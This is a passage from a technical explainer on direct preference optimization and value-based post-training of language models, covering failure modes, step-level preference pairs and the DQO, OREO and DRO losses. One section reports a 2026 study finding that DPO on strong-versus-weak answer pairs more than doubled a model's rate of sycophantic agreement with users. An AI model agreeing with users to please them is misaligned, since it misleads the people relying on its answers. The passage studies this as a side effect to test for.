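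The original experiments were run under similar conditions. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it performed at least as well as PPO.

### Four ways it goes wrong

**DPO can make the preferred answer less likely.** The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 therefore give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the policy produces the preferred answer only about a twentieth as often as the reference model. The lost probability goes to text outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and considers it one possible reason why online methods can outperform plain DPO.

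Some decline in the winners' likelihood is normal, though. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio over the reference's own answers equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the reference to imitate the winners. The winners then resemble the reference's own answers, so their likelihood should fall on average.

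A falling curve is therefore hard to interpret without reading fresh samples from the model. A growing margin is worrying when the samples become repetitive or incoherent. Lambert lists two modified losses that reduce displacement, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO. Another option is to add an imitation loss on the winner, which directly raises its likelihood. *Thomson* combines DPO with supervised training for data where the model also has to learn to follow instructions or formats.

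**Answers get longer.** DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a longer winner can build a larger margin from the same log-ratio per token. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token winner contributes 2 and a 400-token winner contributes 8. Winners in preference data are also often longer than losers. In the data for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model had a winner at least 538 tokens longer than the loser. The problem shows up as a rising average length on a fixed set of prompts, perhaps with higher scores from a judge biased toward long answers.

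One remedy is to average the log-ratios instead of summing them, as *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small language model, does. Both winners above then contribute 0.02, and $\beta$ has to be larger to compensate. The Olmo team instead filtered its chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered math scores right after DPO, because longer reasoning helps with math. But after later reinforcement learning, the model with length control performed better. The researchers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

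A fixed set of preference pairs goes stale during DPO training because it covers less of the policy's output as the policy changes. The margin on the training pairs can keep growing while performance on new prompts stalls or drops. In the Olmo experiments, scores on a chat benchmark and on logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition math scores had not yet peaked. Staleness may not be the only cause, since DPO can also overfit its labels. The Olmo team tunes the number of pairs and stops training early.

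Fresh pairs are the more direct remedy. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that detect software vulnerabilities, samples eight answers per query from the fine-tuned model just before DPO and has a judge sort them into pairs. Online DPO goes further and samples during training. In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. The loss weights both possible outcomes:

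$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

With a soft label of $p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, but with a hard label it keeps falling as the margin grows. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses the comparison. The Ministral team reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO.

New samples add little if the model keeps writing the same thing. Bai and colleagues add a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is an estimate of how often similar responses have appeared in the data and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a new kind of response gets ten times the bonus of one that has appeared 99 times.

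Fresh pairs aren't always necessary. Many of the Olmo pairs come entirely from other models. Qwen3 32B writes the winner, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the loser. The team argues that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger judge to rank them gave an average of 55.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the previous generation's preference data. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always choosing the worst answer as the loser raised it to 57.4.

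**DPO can learn unintended differences between the paired answers.** A strong model's answers differ from a weak model's in correctness, but also in tone, length and readiness to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model produced a higher rate than training only on pairs ranked by a judge.

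This result is awkward for the contrast argument because the pairs that improved reasoning also taught an unwanted habit. Developers have to test for traits the pairs weren't meant to change to catch such side effects. They can prevent these effects by matching the answers in each pair on everything except the intended difference. The multi-turn pairs in *Olmo 3* share the whole conversation up to the last reply, so they differ only in that reply. Pairs can also branch from a shared reasoning step within an answer, so they differ only after that step.

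### Where recent open recipes use DPO

Most of these recipes combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where programs check many of the answers and a model judges the open-ended ones. The team tested the stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using ten benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
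|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 |

These figures come from single evaluation runs, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 is too small to show that DPO beats RLVR. RLVR also ran for only 1,000 steps here, and the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at 2,300 steps. There is better evidence that the two stages add to each other.

Training only on the winning answers did not produce the same gain. In a related test, an SFT model averaged 70.3. More SFT on the winning answers lowered this to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with weak ones raised it to 72.9. The team's explanation is that the model had already learned from better examples, so imitating these answers made it worse, but it could still learn from how they differed from the weak ones.

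DPO helped the 32-billion-parameter chat model, which answers without a long reasoning phase, much more. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, rose from 42.2 to 69.7. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.7 to 35.2 with DPO and then to 67.8 with reinforcement learning. So DPO can improve performance on tasks that have a checkable answer, but reinforcement learning, which used the checker, added a large further gain. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, DPO slightly lowered the reasoning models' scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them well above the SFT level.

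Other recipes differ in where they place DPO and what they want from it:

| Recipe | Position of DPO | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | After SFT, before reinforcement learning | Higher scores at the DPO stage and after the full sequence |
| *Thomson* | Two stages before reinforcement learning, replacing a separate SFT stage | Less loss of general ability than with plain SFT |
| *Limite 1B* | One pass over the pairs, after distillation from another model and before reinforcement learning | No separate figure |
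| *Ministral 3*, chat models | Online DPO after SFT, as the last stage | Closer match to human preferences than SFT or offline DPO |
| *Ministral 3*, reasoning models | Online DPO after SFT and GRPO, as the last stage | Large chat gains at 8 and 14 billion parameters, no significant gain on public benchmarks at 3 billion |

The gains can also be small. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to produce formal reasoning that a solver can check. Its 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models solved 7,213 of the same problems at least once. DPO solved 25 others that SFT missed, and SFT solved 8 that DPO missed. DPO more clearly improved reliability, raising the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points at 27 billion parameters.

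Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning for preference tuning in several comparisons. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-type methods and synthetic preferences, because these methods are simple and make it quick to try new data. He also considers the data and the initial model far more important than the choice among DPO variants.

Recipes differ on whether DPO should come before or after reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, puts DPO first to establish taste and safety, warning that reinforcement learning will otherwise sacrifice politeness or a safeguard to complete a few more tasks. The Ministral team runs DPO last on its reasoning models because they had fallen behind in conversation. The Olmo results suggest that early DPO doesn't fully protect chat quality. During reinforcement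 learning, the 32-billion-parameter chat model fell from 69.7 to 59.8 on AlpacaEval, and the reasoning model of the same size fell from 78.6 to 74.2, then to 69.1 with longer training. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 50.6 to 52.1.

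## Preferences between steps: the intermediate option

When DPO compares the correct pens solution with the failed one, it penalizes the failed solution's correct subtraction as much as its multiplication error. One remedy is to cut both solutions off just after they diverge, so that one ends at "36" and the other at "38". The loss function stays the same but applies to less text.

### The same loss on a shorter text

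Let $p$ be the prefix that two solutions share, and let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the better and the worse next step. The probability of the prefix followed by a step is a product, so the log-ratio of a truncated solution splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(p,s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p,s \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(s \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,p)}$$

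The first part is the same for both solutions. DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other, so the prefix drops out:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(s_w \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x,p)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(s_l \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x,p)}$$

This is ordinary DPO with the problem $x$ and the prefix $p$ together as the prompt. The normalizer still cancels because it depends only on $x$ and $p$. The loss doesn't penalize correct early steps or include any text after the compared steps.

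A person or a stronger model can judge the two steps directly and label the better one. Alternatively, the model being trained can continue several times from each step, and the step with the higher success rate is labeled as preferred. Direct judgments usually measure whether a step is correct, while success rates estimate how likely the model is to succeed from that step.

### Finding the first mistake

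*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) built about 10,000 preference pairs in three stages. First, a model solved math problems in numbered steps, and the solutions with wrong final answers were kept. A person or GPT-4 then checked each solution up to its first wrong step, which became the loser. Finally, the model generated several continuations from the correct steps before the mistake, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the winner. Such a continuation can still begin with an error, so a person or GPT-4 may have to filter the winners as well.

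In one of their examples, the model correctly computes 2104 − 4609 = −2505 and then has to find the smallest positive number that differs from this by a multiple of 12. It writes −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30, but the sum is 15. This step is the rejected one, and the preferred step divides by 12 and gets 3. The three correct steps before the error stay in the prefix.

The judge only locates the mistake, and the model writes the correction. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.8% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's wording, which the model is unlikely to produce itself and which is therefore harder to learn. The difference is only about 35 of the 5,000 test problems.

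Other designs change which steps the model trains on. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO creates rejected responses by generating errors at chosen steps. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead train a process reward model and use its scores for every step in the chain.

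### Pairs from tree search

Tree search can produce step pairs without anyone looking for mistakes. In Monte Carlo tree search, the model repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, writes several possible next steps, and uses the results to update the values of the earlier steps that led there. Each step gets an estimated action value $Q$, and alternative steps that branch from the same point share a prefix.

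Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) applied this to Mistral-7B in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. At each depth of the tree, they formed a preference pair from the next steps with the highest and lowest $Q$ values. The $Q$ estimates combined the correctness of the final answer with the model's own confidence that its reasoning was right. After each round of DPO, they used the updated model to build new trees.

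They also softened the labels. If the search visited the winner 30 times and the loser 10 times, the loss treats the label as having a 25% chance of being wrong. So a pair with nearly equal visit counts has little influence.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, added a small value function. They searched over 15,000 training questions with a version of DeepSeekMath-7B that could run Python code. The value function is a single extra layer on top of the policy, and the loss has three terms:

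- the DPO loss on the two steps
- a penalty if the value layer doesn't rate the better step above the worse one by a set margin
- a penalty on the difference between the policy's margin $m$ and the gap in the value layer's ratings

The last term uses a learned value to train the policy, so this method is partly value-based. Removing the term lowered the MATH score from 59.5% to 58.3%. After training, using the value layer to guide a search over next steps raised the score to between 64.4% and 67.2%, depending on the width of the search.

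Chen and colleagues also found that the policy's log-ratios ranked training pairs well but did poorly on pairs from new questions. The value layer was more stable. A growing margin on step pairs is therefore no better evidence of progress than a growing margin on whole answers.

### What step pairs have to do with advantages

A final-answer check is enough to produce step pairs, through the success rates of continuations. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, work out what a model learns from them. They replace the reward in DPO's derivation with the advantage of a step, which gives the optimal policy

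$$\pi^*(s \mid x,p) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,p)\,e^{A(p,s)/\beta}$$

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning has the same optimum. It imitates the model's own samples but weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, so helpful steps count for more.

In the pens problem, the advantages of "36" and "38" were +0.18 and −0.72. The difference of 0.9 equals the difference between their success rates, 0.95 and 0.05, because both steps start from the same value. A labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model would therefore choose "36" 71% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy writes "38" 4% of the time, down from 20%. This method assigns credit to the right step without using a critic.

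The result requires the prefix and both steps to come from the reference policy, and the better step to win with probability $\sigma(A_w - A_l)$. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar theorem with both steps drawn from the reference. The designs above break the condition on win probability because they always choose the step with the higher estimate, or the one judged correct. A pair with success rates of 95% and 5% then gets the same label as one with 95% and 90%, and in both cases the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

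The advantage estimates also have to be accurate, and the starting model must not be over-trained. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a toy task where a model must find a path through a star-shaped graph. Training on step pairs sharply reduced errors when it started from an early checkpoint, but it gave no benefit over further imitation when the starting model had already memorized the training graphs. Such a model succeeds so reliably on its training problems that its continuations no longer show which step was critical.

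Their math experiments only approximate the theorem. They paired a complete correct solution with an incorrect one that they cut off at the first step with the lowest estimated success rate. The two need not share a prefix, so training can still penalize correct early steps, but it ignores everything after the cut. 7-billion-parameter models trained on this data did about as well as models trained by imitation on eight times as much synthetic data. Standard DPO on arbitrary correct–incorrect pairs did not improve on the imitation-trained model. These results are good evidence for choosing the cut carefully, but less direct evidence for the theorem.

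### Accounting for how much better a step is

One way to recover the lost size of the difference is to put it into the loss. *CPL* (2024) does this with advantage estimates. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, derive a similar correction from the soft Bellman equation. By that equation, the reward of a step is its scaled log-ratio plus the value before the step minus the value after it. For two steps from the same prefix, the value before them cancels, but the values after them do not. With $V^*(p,s)$ for the value after step $s$, the loss becomes

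$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \gamma\,[V^*(p,s_w) - V^*(p,s_l)]\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ scales the correction, which uses values from a process reward model. In one example pair, the steps score 0.934 and 0.258. With $\gamma = 1$, this large difference in score gives the pair a weight of 0.66 at the start of training, instead of 0.50, so the pair has a stronger effect on the model.

The derivation doesn't fit this use perfectly, because it assumes that the label reflects each step's immediate reward, separate from its future value. With only a final-answer reward, "36" and "38" both have an immediate reward of zero, so neither would be preferred. If the label instead reflects $Q$, then by the soft Bellman equation $m$ should equal the difference in $Q$, with no correction. Yi and colleagues use the same reward model for both the label and the values. In practice, the correction mostly gives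 training information about how decisive each comparison was.

The value-based margin seems to help. The researchers sampled trees for 10,000 problems and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6% without a margin, 70.1% with a fixed margin and 71.0% with the value-based one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.8%, 49.2% and 51.2%. Compared with using no margin, the value-based margin gained 7 problems for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

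The table compares step pairs with whole-answer DPO on MATH, or on MATH500 for SPPD:

| Work and model | Before | Whole-answer DPO | Step pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-7B | 56.9 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Yi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

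Lai and colleagues' rows are the cleanest comparison because both methods used 5,000 examples. In the last row, the step pairs came after whole-answer DPO, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* concludes that step-aware preferences produce more faithful reasoning than training on final answers alone. The accuracy figures support a more modest conclusion, with gains of roughly one to three points in most cases and a small loss in one.

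### When a step pair misleads

A step can look better than another but lead to the correct answer less often. In the pens problem, the model might write "8 pens are two thirds of a box", which is true and leads to the correct answer, 28, by way of 7/3 boxes. Suppose the model handles the fractions correctly only 60% of the time, but succeeds 95% of the time after "3 × 12 = 36". If a judge prefers the fraction step because it seems more insightful, training on that preference makes the model less accurate. The loss can't account for this because it doesn't include the rest of the solution.

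The value correction could help here if the values came from a separate source. The preferred step would then have the lower value, so with $\gamma = 1$ the pair's initial weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.41. But in SPPD the preferred step always has the higher score, so the correction can only strengthen the label.

Success rates can also favor a bad step that the model usually recovers from. Setlur and colleagues describe how this could reinforce itself. If the model often writes an irrelevant step and still reaches the right answer on training problems, the step gets a high estimated success rate. Training then makes the step more common, which raises the estimate further. Small differences in success rate are also hard to measure. If two steps lead to success 60% and 50% of the time, comparing eight continuations from each will give the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

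A weak judge can cancel the benefit of comparing steps instead of whole answers, which probably explains the one loss in the table. On MATH, Xie and colleagues' step labels were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for whole-answer labels. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the step labels were more accurate (94.4% against 89.2%), and step pairs gave the better model. When the researchers added reference solutions on MATH, label accuracy rose to 97.9% and the model's score rose to 34.7%. Without a reference answer, the model's self-evaluation on MATH was no better than chance at telling right from wrong.

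### Agents and multi-turn pairs

For an agent, the natural step is a turn. The transcript also contains text that the model didn't write, such as web pages and error messages, and this text has to stay out of the loss. The probability of a run is the product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds the same way whichever model is acting, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio between policy and reference. Including the observation tokens in the loss would train the model to predict the web pages that appear in successful runs.

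The two turns also have to start from the same state, or their starting values don't cancel. A matching transcript doesn't guarantee this. If one agent has already found the right booking site by turn 5 and another is still searching, comparing their fifth turns mostly rewards the first agent for its earlier work.

One approach is to edit a failed run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused the failure. It then pairs that step with a correction it has validated.

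### When to choose step pairs over a value function

Step pairs suit feedback given as comparisons. A reviewer may know which of two next steps in a proof is better without being able to score either, and DPO can use that judgment directly.

Step-level preferences also suit tasks where branching takes little compute and memory is scarce. Chen and colleagues note that PPO typically keeps four models in its training pipeline: the policy, the reference, a reward model and a critic. Step-level DPO needs only the first two during training. Lai and colleagues used fewer than 500 training steps. With reference solutions, Xie and colleagues gained 5.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 5.8 on MATH. They cite gains of 6.4 and 4.8 points for Math-Shepherd, which used PPO with a process reward model. The starting models had different training data, so the comparison shows only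 that the gains are of similar size.

Building the pairs uses much of the compute that the method saves. Yi and colleagues ran 64 rounds of tree sampling for each problem, and the pairs become outdated as the policy changes. Repeating the process with the improved model raised its MATH500 score from 71.0% to 72.2%. They didn't update the reward model, and they warn that it may become unreliable as the policy continues to change.

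A value function is the more natural choice when every step already has a numerical score, because preference pairs discard much of that information. It also has an advantage when an agent can't return to an earlier state, since a critic can learn from single runs. Long reasoning creates a different problem for methods that look for the first mistake. When a model drops a failing approach and switches to another, the first attempt may not be a mistake worth removing, and penalizing it could discourage useful exploration.

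## How value-based training uses rewards inside an answer

A log of single runs with a score on each step contains no pairs for DPO to compare. A method can still learn from each answer separately if it learns a value for every partial answer alongside the policy. Ji and colleagues' DQO (Direct Q-function Optimization) does this offline. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method called OREO. Both methods turn the soft Bellman equation into a loss.

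### The soft Bellman equation

In the derivation of DPO, this equation described the log-ratios of the best policy. Rearranged, it describes how value changes along an answer:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The drop in value from one state to the next equals the step's reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. A step that earns a reward lowers the value by that amount, because the reward is no longer in the future. If a step earns no reward but improves the chance of success, the value rises, and the best policy makes that step more likely than the reference does.

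The soft value $V^*$, which includes future drift penalties, follows from a formula that works backward from the end of the answer, where the value is zero:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a) + V^*(s'))/\beta}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$. The formula is a kind of average over the reference's next steps that gives extra weight to good ones. It approaches the plain average as $\beta$ becomes very large, and the value of the best available step as $\beta$ becomes very small.

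Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a converse for a version of the equation without a reference policy. If a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are optimal. This is because the equation gives each action's probability in terms of the values, and the probabilities in a state must add up to 1. That forces each state's value to match the formula above, starting from the last step and working backward. Wang and colleagues extended the result to language models.

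Training can therefore measure how far the two sides of the equation are apart and shrink the gap. For a value network $V_\phi$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, the gap at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r(s_t,a_t) + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

### The two DQO losses

Ji and colleagues start from soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns an action value $Q$, a state value $V$ and a policy. With $\rho_t$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio at step $t$, its two value losses are

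$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t) + \rho_t)^2\big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - V_\phi(s_{t+1}))^2\big]$$

For a language model, $Q$ would be another very large network. DQO removes it with two substitutions. In the first loss it replaces $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $r(s_t,a_t) + V_\phi(s_{t+1})$, which is exact because writing a token only appends it to the text. In the second it uses the relation between the best policy and its values:

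$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = V_\phi(s_t) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Both losses then become the average of $\delta_t^2$, which the value loss minimizes by adjusting $\phi$ and the policy loss by adjusting $\theta$. The policy also serves as the Q-function because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Adding the state's value to a token's scaled log-ratio gives that token's action value.

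A process reward is included in the term $r(s_t,a_t)$ in $\delta_t$. With only a final-answer check, this term is zero until the last token. If a grader also scores a reasoning step, that score is added at the token that completes the step, and the rest of the loss doesn't need to change.

Ji and colleagues tried this with synthetic step scores. They cut each failed answer into $n$ segments, sampled 20 completions from each prefix, and found the longest prefix from which at least one completion succeeded. Each segment in that prefix received a reward of $1/n$. This is the same lenient rule as accepting a step if any of eight completions succeeds, but with 20 attempts, the false multiplication in the pens problem would earn the reward about 64% of the time. Adding these scores raised the accuracy of Gemma 7B by 0.53 points on GSM8K and 0.32 on MATH when the model always chose its most likely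 token. With random sampling, the MATH score fell slightly. The small gains may be due more to the quality of the labels than to any limit on DQO's ability to use better ones.

### One decision per answer gives DRO

If the whole answer is a single action, there is only one step, and the value afterward is zero. The loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

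*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), designed for feedback such as a thumbs-up on a single reply. DRO is a bandit method, but it still needs a value network. The value $V(x)$ of a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$, a normalizer term that cancels in DPO when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. With only one answer per prompt, the term doesn't cancel, so DRO has to learn it.

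In ordinary online training, subtracting a value from the reward reduces noise without changing the result on average, but with a fixed dataset, a wrong value can change the result. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The correct soft value is 1, so the loss keeps the answers at their reference probabilities. If the value were 0, the loss would push each logged answer toward 7.4 times its reference probability, which is impossible if those answers are most of what the model writes. Richemond and colleagues bound the error that a wrong value causes in the policy. The bound is zero if the policy has the same answer probabilities as the data source, and it generally loosens as those probabilities differ more.

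### OREO's losses and its three versions

OREO checks the equation from each position to the end of the answer instead of one step at a time. Let $R_t$ be the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Wang and colleagues use

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t + \sum_{i \ge t}\rho_i\Big)^2$$

$$L_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t + \rho_t + \mathrm{sg}\Big[\sum_{i>t}\rho_i\Big]\Big)^2 + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}$$

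The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the bracketed sum as a constant. Without it, the last token of a 500-token answer would receive a gradient from 500 terms and the first token from only one. The extra term $L_{\text{reg}}$ directly penalizes drift from the reference and is meant to stabilize training.

In this form, a process reward counts toward $R_t$ only for the step that earned it and the steps before it. Wang and colleagues tested only a final reward of 1 for success.

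The three versions of OREO differ in what counts as an action. The standard version treats each token as an action. The step version treats each reasoning step as an action and splits the text at line breaks, or at line breaks and periods for MATH. In the response version, the policy loss keeps only the term for $t = 0$, which makes it the DRO loss plus the drift penalty. The token and step versions performed similarly, and the response version did worse.

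### A two-step example

Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps. Under the reference policy, the first step is equally likely to be good or bad. The second step succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good first step and 0.1 after a bad one. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

The soft values follow from the formula, working backward:

- after the good step, $0.5\log(0.8e^2 + 0.2) = 0.905$
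- after the bad step, $0.5\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.247$
- at the start, $0.5\log(0.5e^{0.905/0.5} + 0.5e^{0.247/0.5}) = 0.677$

The best policy chooses the good first step with probability $0.5e^{(0.905-0.677)/0.5} = 0.79$. The table gives the four possible answers, with log-ratios already multiplied by $\beta$:

| Answer | Reference probability | Optimal probability | First step | Second step | Sum |
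|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then success | 0.40 | 0.763 | +0.228 | +0.095 | +0.323 |
| Good, then failure | 0.10 | 0.026 | +0.228 | −0.905 | −0.677 |
| Bad, then success | 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.430 | +0.753 | +0.323 |
| Bad, then failure | 0.45 | 0.116 | −0.430 | −0.247 | −0.677 |

The sum is the reward minus the starting value, so it is the same for both successful answers. A whole-response loss such as DRO's constrains only this sum, while a step loss constrains each part of it if the critic's values are correct.

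The difference affects even the first update, when the policy equals the reference and all its log-ratios are zero. On the answer "bad, then success", the whole-response gap is +0.323, so training raises the probability of both steps, pushing equally on each. With a correct critic, the one-step gaps are −0.430 and +0.753, so training lowers the probability of the bad first step, even though the whole answer succeeded, and raises that of the recovery.

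A process reward changes these targets at a specific point in the answer. If a grader adds 0.2 for a good first step, the starting value becomes 0.841 and the optimal chance of the good step rises to 0.85. For the answer "good, then failure", the first one-step gap is 0.2 + 0.905 − 0.841 = +0.264, while the whole-response gap is 0.2 − 0.841 = −0.641. Both losses still have the same optimum, because the bonus also changes the totals of the answers that earned it.

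### When the sums are enough

Suppose the data contain only the answer "bad, then success", and the starting value is known. The whole-response loss is zero for the optimal policy, which takes the bad step 21% of the time and recovers from it 45% of the time. The loss is also zero for a policy that takes the bad step 69% of the time and recovers 14% of the time, because both policies produce this answer with a probability of about 0.095.

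With only the two successful answers in the data, the chance of the good step can be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.90. Adding either failed answer fixes it at 0.79. With all four answers, the starting value doesn't have to be known in advance, because only one value makes the four probabilities add up to 1.

This holds in general. Richemond and colleagues prove that the DRO loss has a unique optimum when the data cover every answer the reference model can generate. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal probabilities of complete answers determine the policy at every step. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with it. For the good step, this is 0.763 + 0.026 = 0.789.

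So the advantage of a step loss has to come from limited data and imperfect networks. Even with limited data, splitting the loss into steps adds no information by itself, because any policy that fits the sums can be given intermediate values that satisfy the step equations on the same answers. For example, for the policy that chooses the bad step 69% of the time, assigning a value of 0.84 to the state after that step makes both one-step gaps on the answer "bad, then success" zero too.

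A critic helps if it predicts a value lower than 0.84. Its input is the partial answer, and it has been trained on many other problems, including some where a similar bad step led to failure. If it generalizes from those problems and predicts about 0.25, the step loss can correct the policy on an answer where the sum alone couldn't.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence that a critic can do this better than the policy. At the optimum, the change in the critic's value over a reasoning step should equal the policy's scaled log-ratio for that step. When the model made an error adding up money in one grade-school problem, the critic's value fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the policy's log-ratios showed a much smaller drop. On a harder problem, only the critic ranked the correct next step above the wrong one. They suggest this is because a policy has to score every possible next token from one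 internal summary of the text, while the critic can process the chosen token before judging it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the critic is right.

An inaccurate value network can make the trained model worse. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, DRO scored higher than a token-level version of OREO on all three text-generation tasks with both models. They attribute this to the difficulty of training a value network to be accurate at every position.

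### The λ-return: how far to trust the critic

The one-step gap relies on bootstrapping, so it passes on the critic's mistakes. The final reward also spreads slowly to earlier tokens. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) describe this in *ShiQ* for the case where every state has its own table entry. The first update affects only the last token, the second reaches the token before it, and a 500-token answer needs 500 updates before the reward reaches the first token. They expect neural networks to behave similarly.

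A longer target uses more of the recorded answer before relying on the critic. The $n$-step return adds up the next $n$ rewards, subtracts their drift penalties, and then adds the critic's value for the state reached:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\big(r_{t+l} - \rho_{t+l}\big) + V_\phi(s_{t+n})$$

The λ-return averages these targets over different lengths. Each additional step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$, so the one-step target gets a weight of $1-\lambda$, the two-step target $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, and so on. At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step target remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the target runs to the end of the answer and leaves out the critic's later predictions, as OREO's losses do. The λ-return replaces the entire one-step target in DQO's value loss, but only the critic's value for the next state in its policy loss.

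Ji and colleagues got their best results at $\lambda = 1$. Reducing it to 0.95 lowered Gemma's score from 64.51% to 60.20% on GSM8K and from 24.90% to 22.60% on MATH. At 0.95, the target extends only about 20 tokens ahead on average, so the final reward has almost no direct influence on a token 200 positions from the end and has to reach it through the critic's value estimates.

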